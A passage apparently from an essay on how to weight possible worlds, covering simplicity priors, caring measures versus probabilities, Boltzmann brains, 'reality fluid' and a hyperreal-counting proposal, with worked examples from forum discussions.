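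But the result depends on the programming language. Matolcsi notes that in some languages the shortest programs would include one for the laws of physics plus a Bigfoot standing in the next room. In the discussion under Benya's post, Dai was also wary of making simplicity a standard for what we should value. He argued that because a brain holds only a finite amount of information, its distribution of care can't differ too much from some rule of this kind, so the rule may look reasonable even if it has the wrong values.

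Benya accepts that if every possible experience occurs somewhere, a world's simple appearance is not evidence that it is simple, because many complicated worlds look simple too. Somebody who cares more about simple worlds should still act as if she lived in one. Another participant objected that most complicated worlds don't look simple, so our orderly surroundings ought to surprise us. Garrabrant answers this kind of question by asking by what measure they are surprising, since he denies that there is one. His position is consistent, but it leaves the order unexplained, and most people would want an explanation.

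Matolcsi, in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, reports that he doesn't love simplicity that much. He could just as well care about worlds for their drama or beauty, and puts only about 0.1% of his care on mathematical simplicity. But dramatic worlds would probably contain dragons, whereas everything he sees seems to obey simple laws. For any other feature that he cares about, he puts the chance that he can best promote it from a simple-looking world at a quarter of 0.1%. The comparison is then

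0.001 × 1 against 0.999 × 0.00025,

so four fifths of his influence on what he values comes through simple worlds. He later raises this to 99%, mainly because he has little idea how to help the others. He admits that the numbers are made up.

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with care in place of the prior probability and influence in place of the posterior. Like Felix with the mugger, Matolcsi limits how much each part of his care can contribute. His values can also change the answer to a scientific question. Suppose one theory says that all of a million universes can support life, another says that only one can, and the theories are otherwise equally plausible. A thirder would give the second theory a probability of about one in a million, because it predicts so few observers. Matolcsi would bet on it as if its probability were about 8%, because he cares partly about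 how good the average life would be if that theory were true, however few lives there were.

### Worlds that cannot affect one another

In ordinary decisions, caring more about some possible worlds than others can't replace knowledge of causes. Suppose a student thinks she has a 60% chance of passing a history test if she doesn't study and an 80% chance if she does. If she cared only about the worlds in which she passes, she would have no reason to study.

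The caring view can describe her decision, but only if the weights are attached to something that studying doesn't affect. She might give 0.6 to worlds where she would pass anyway, 0.2 to worlds where she would pass only if she studied, and 0.2 to worlds where she would fail in any case. Studying helps her in the second group. The worlds in all three groups are states in Savage's sense, so we can rescale between them for the usual reason. If we attached the weights to passing and failing instead, her choice would change the weights, and we could no longer rescale freely, as we saw when Ruth had her wiring repaired.

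If two worlds could exchange goods or messages, they would be more like two cities in one world. How much the student cares about each city and how likely she is to be in it would then be separate questions. We can ask the same questions about isolated worlds, but on Garrabrant's view only the question about caring has an answer. The view is therefore most plausible where no world can affect another and no further fact makes one more likely to be ours.

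### Degrees of reality, or no measure at all

Those who think some worlds are more real than others can say that we care equally about everyone, and that the weights are a property of the worlds. Forum writers sometimes call a world's degree of reality its "reality fluid". An advantage of this view is that people can be wrong about the weights, but it is hard to see how they could find out. Nothing would look or feel different if the far side of a room were less real than the near side. The choice of measure is still as arbitrary as before, even though the correct measure is now supposed to be a fact about the worlds.

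Some such measure may be necessary to explain why we see an orderly world. *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* includes Nevin Climenhaga's objection that, if every mathematically possible universe exists, most observers should be *Boltzmann brains*, which form by chance from drifting particles. One popular measure gives less reality to moments that take longer to describe. Specifying when a particular brain will form by chance takes an enormous number of binary digits, so such brains seem to count for almost nothing. But it may be shorter to describe an ordinary person and add "find the first copy in the chaos that comes later". If that takes twenty more digits, the chance copy has about a millionth of the original's weight, which is small but far more than the longer description would give it.

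Under the same measure, a civilisation could make itself easier to describe, and therefore more real, by building the largest obelisk in the universe. Matolcsi treats the weights as his own values, so he can refuse to care about obelisks, but someone who thinks the measure is a fact would have to consider building one.

*PSA*, a 2026 forum post, proposes doing without a measure. It draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's work on the *hyperreals*, a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. With these numbers, we could count how often each thing we might observe next occurs across all possible worlds, then divide by the total to get probabilities. We could add up the effects of our actions in the same way.

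The post acknowledges that the result of an infinite sum would depend on the order of its terms. Suppose there are infinitely many wakings after heads and infinitely many after tails. Heads wakings make up half of the list if we alternate between the two kinds, but a third if we list two tails wakings for every heads waking. The post suggests that the only principled order may come from a computer that runs through all programs. That might bring back a preference for simple worlds, along with the arbitrary choice of language. The proposal also doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains.

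One reader objected that counting gives the wrong answer even for a biased coin, which has two outcomes with unequal probabilities. The post's author replied that we would add up whole universes but use the ordinary quantum weights within each. The reader preferred a single rule for both levels and doubted that simplicity would emerge from the sum. For Sleeping Beauty, the author would still derive the betting odds from Beauty's preferences.
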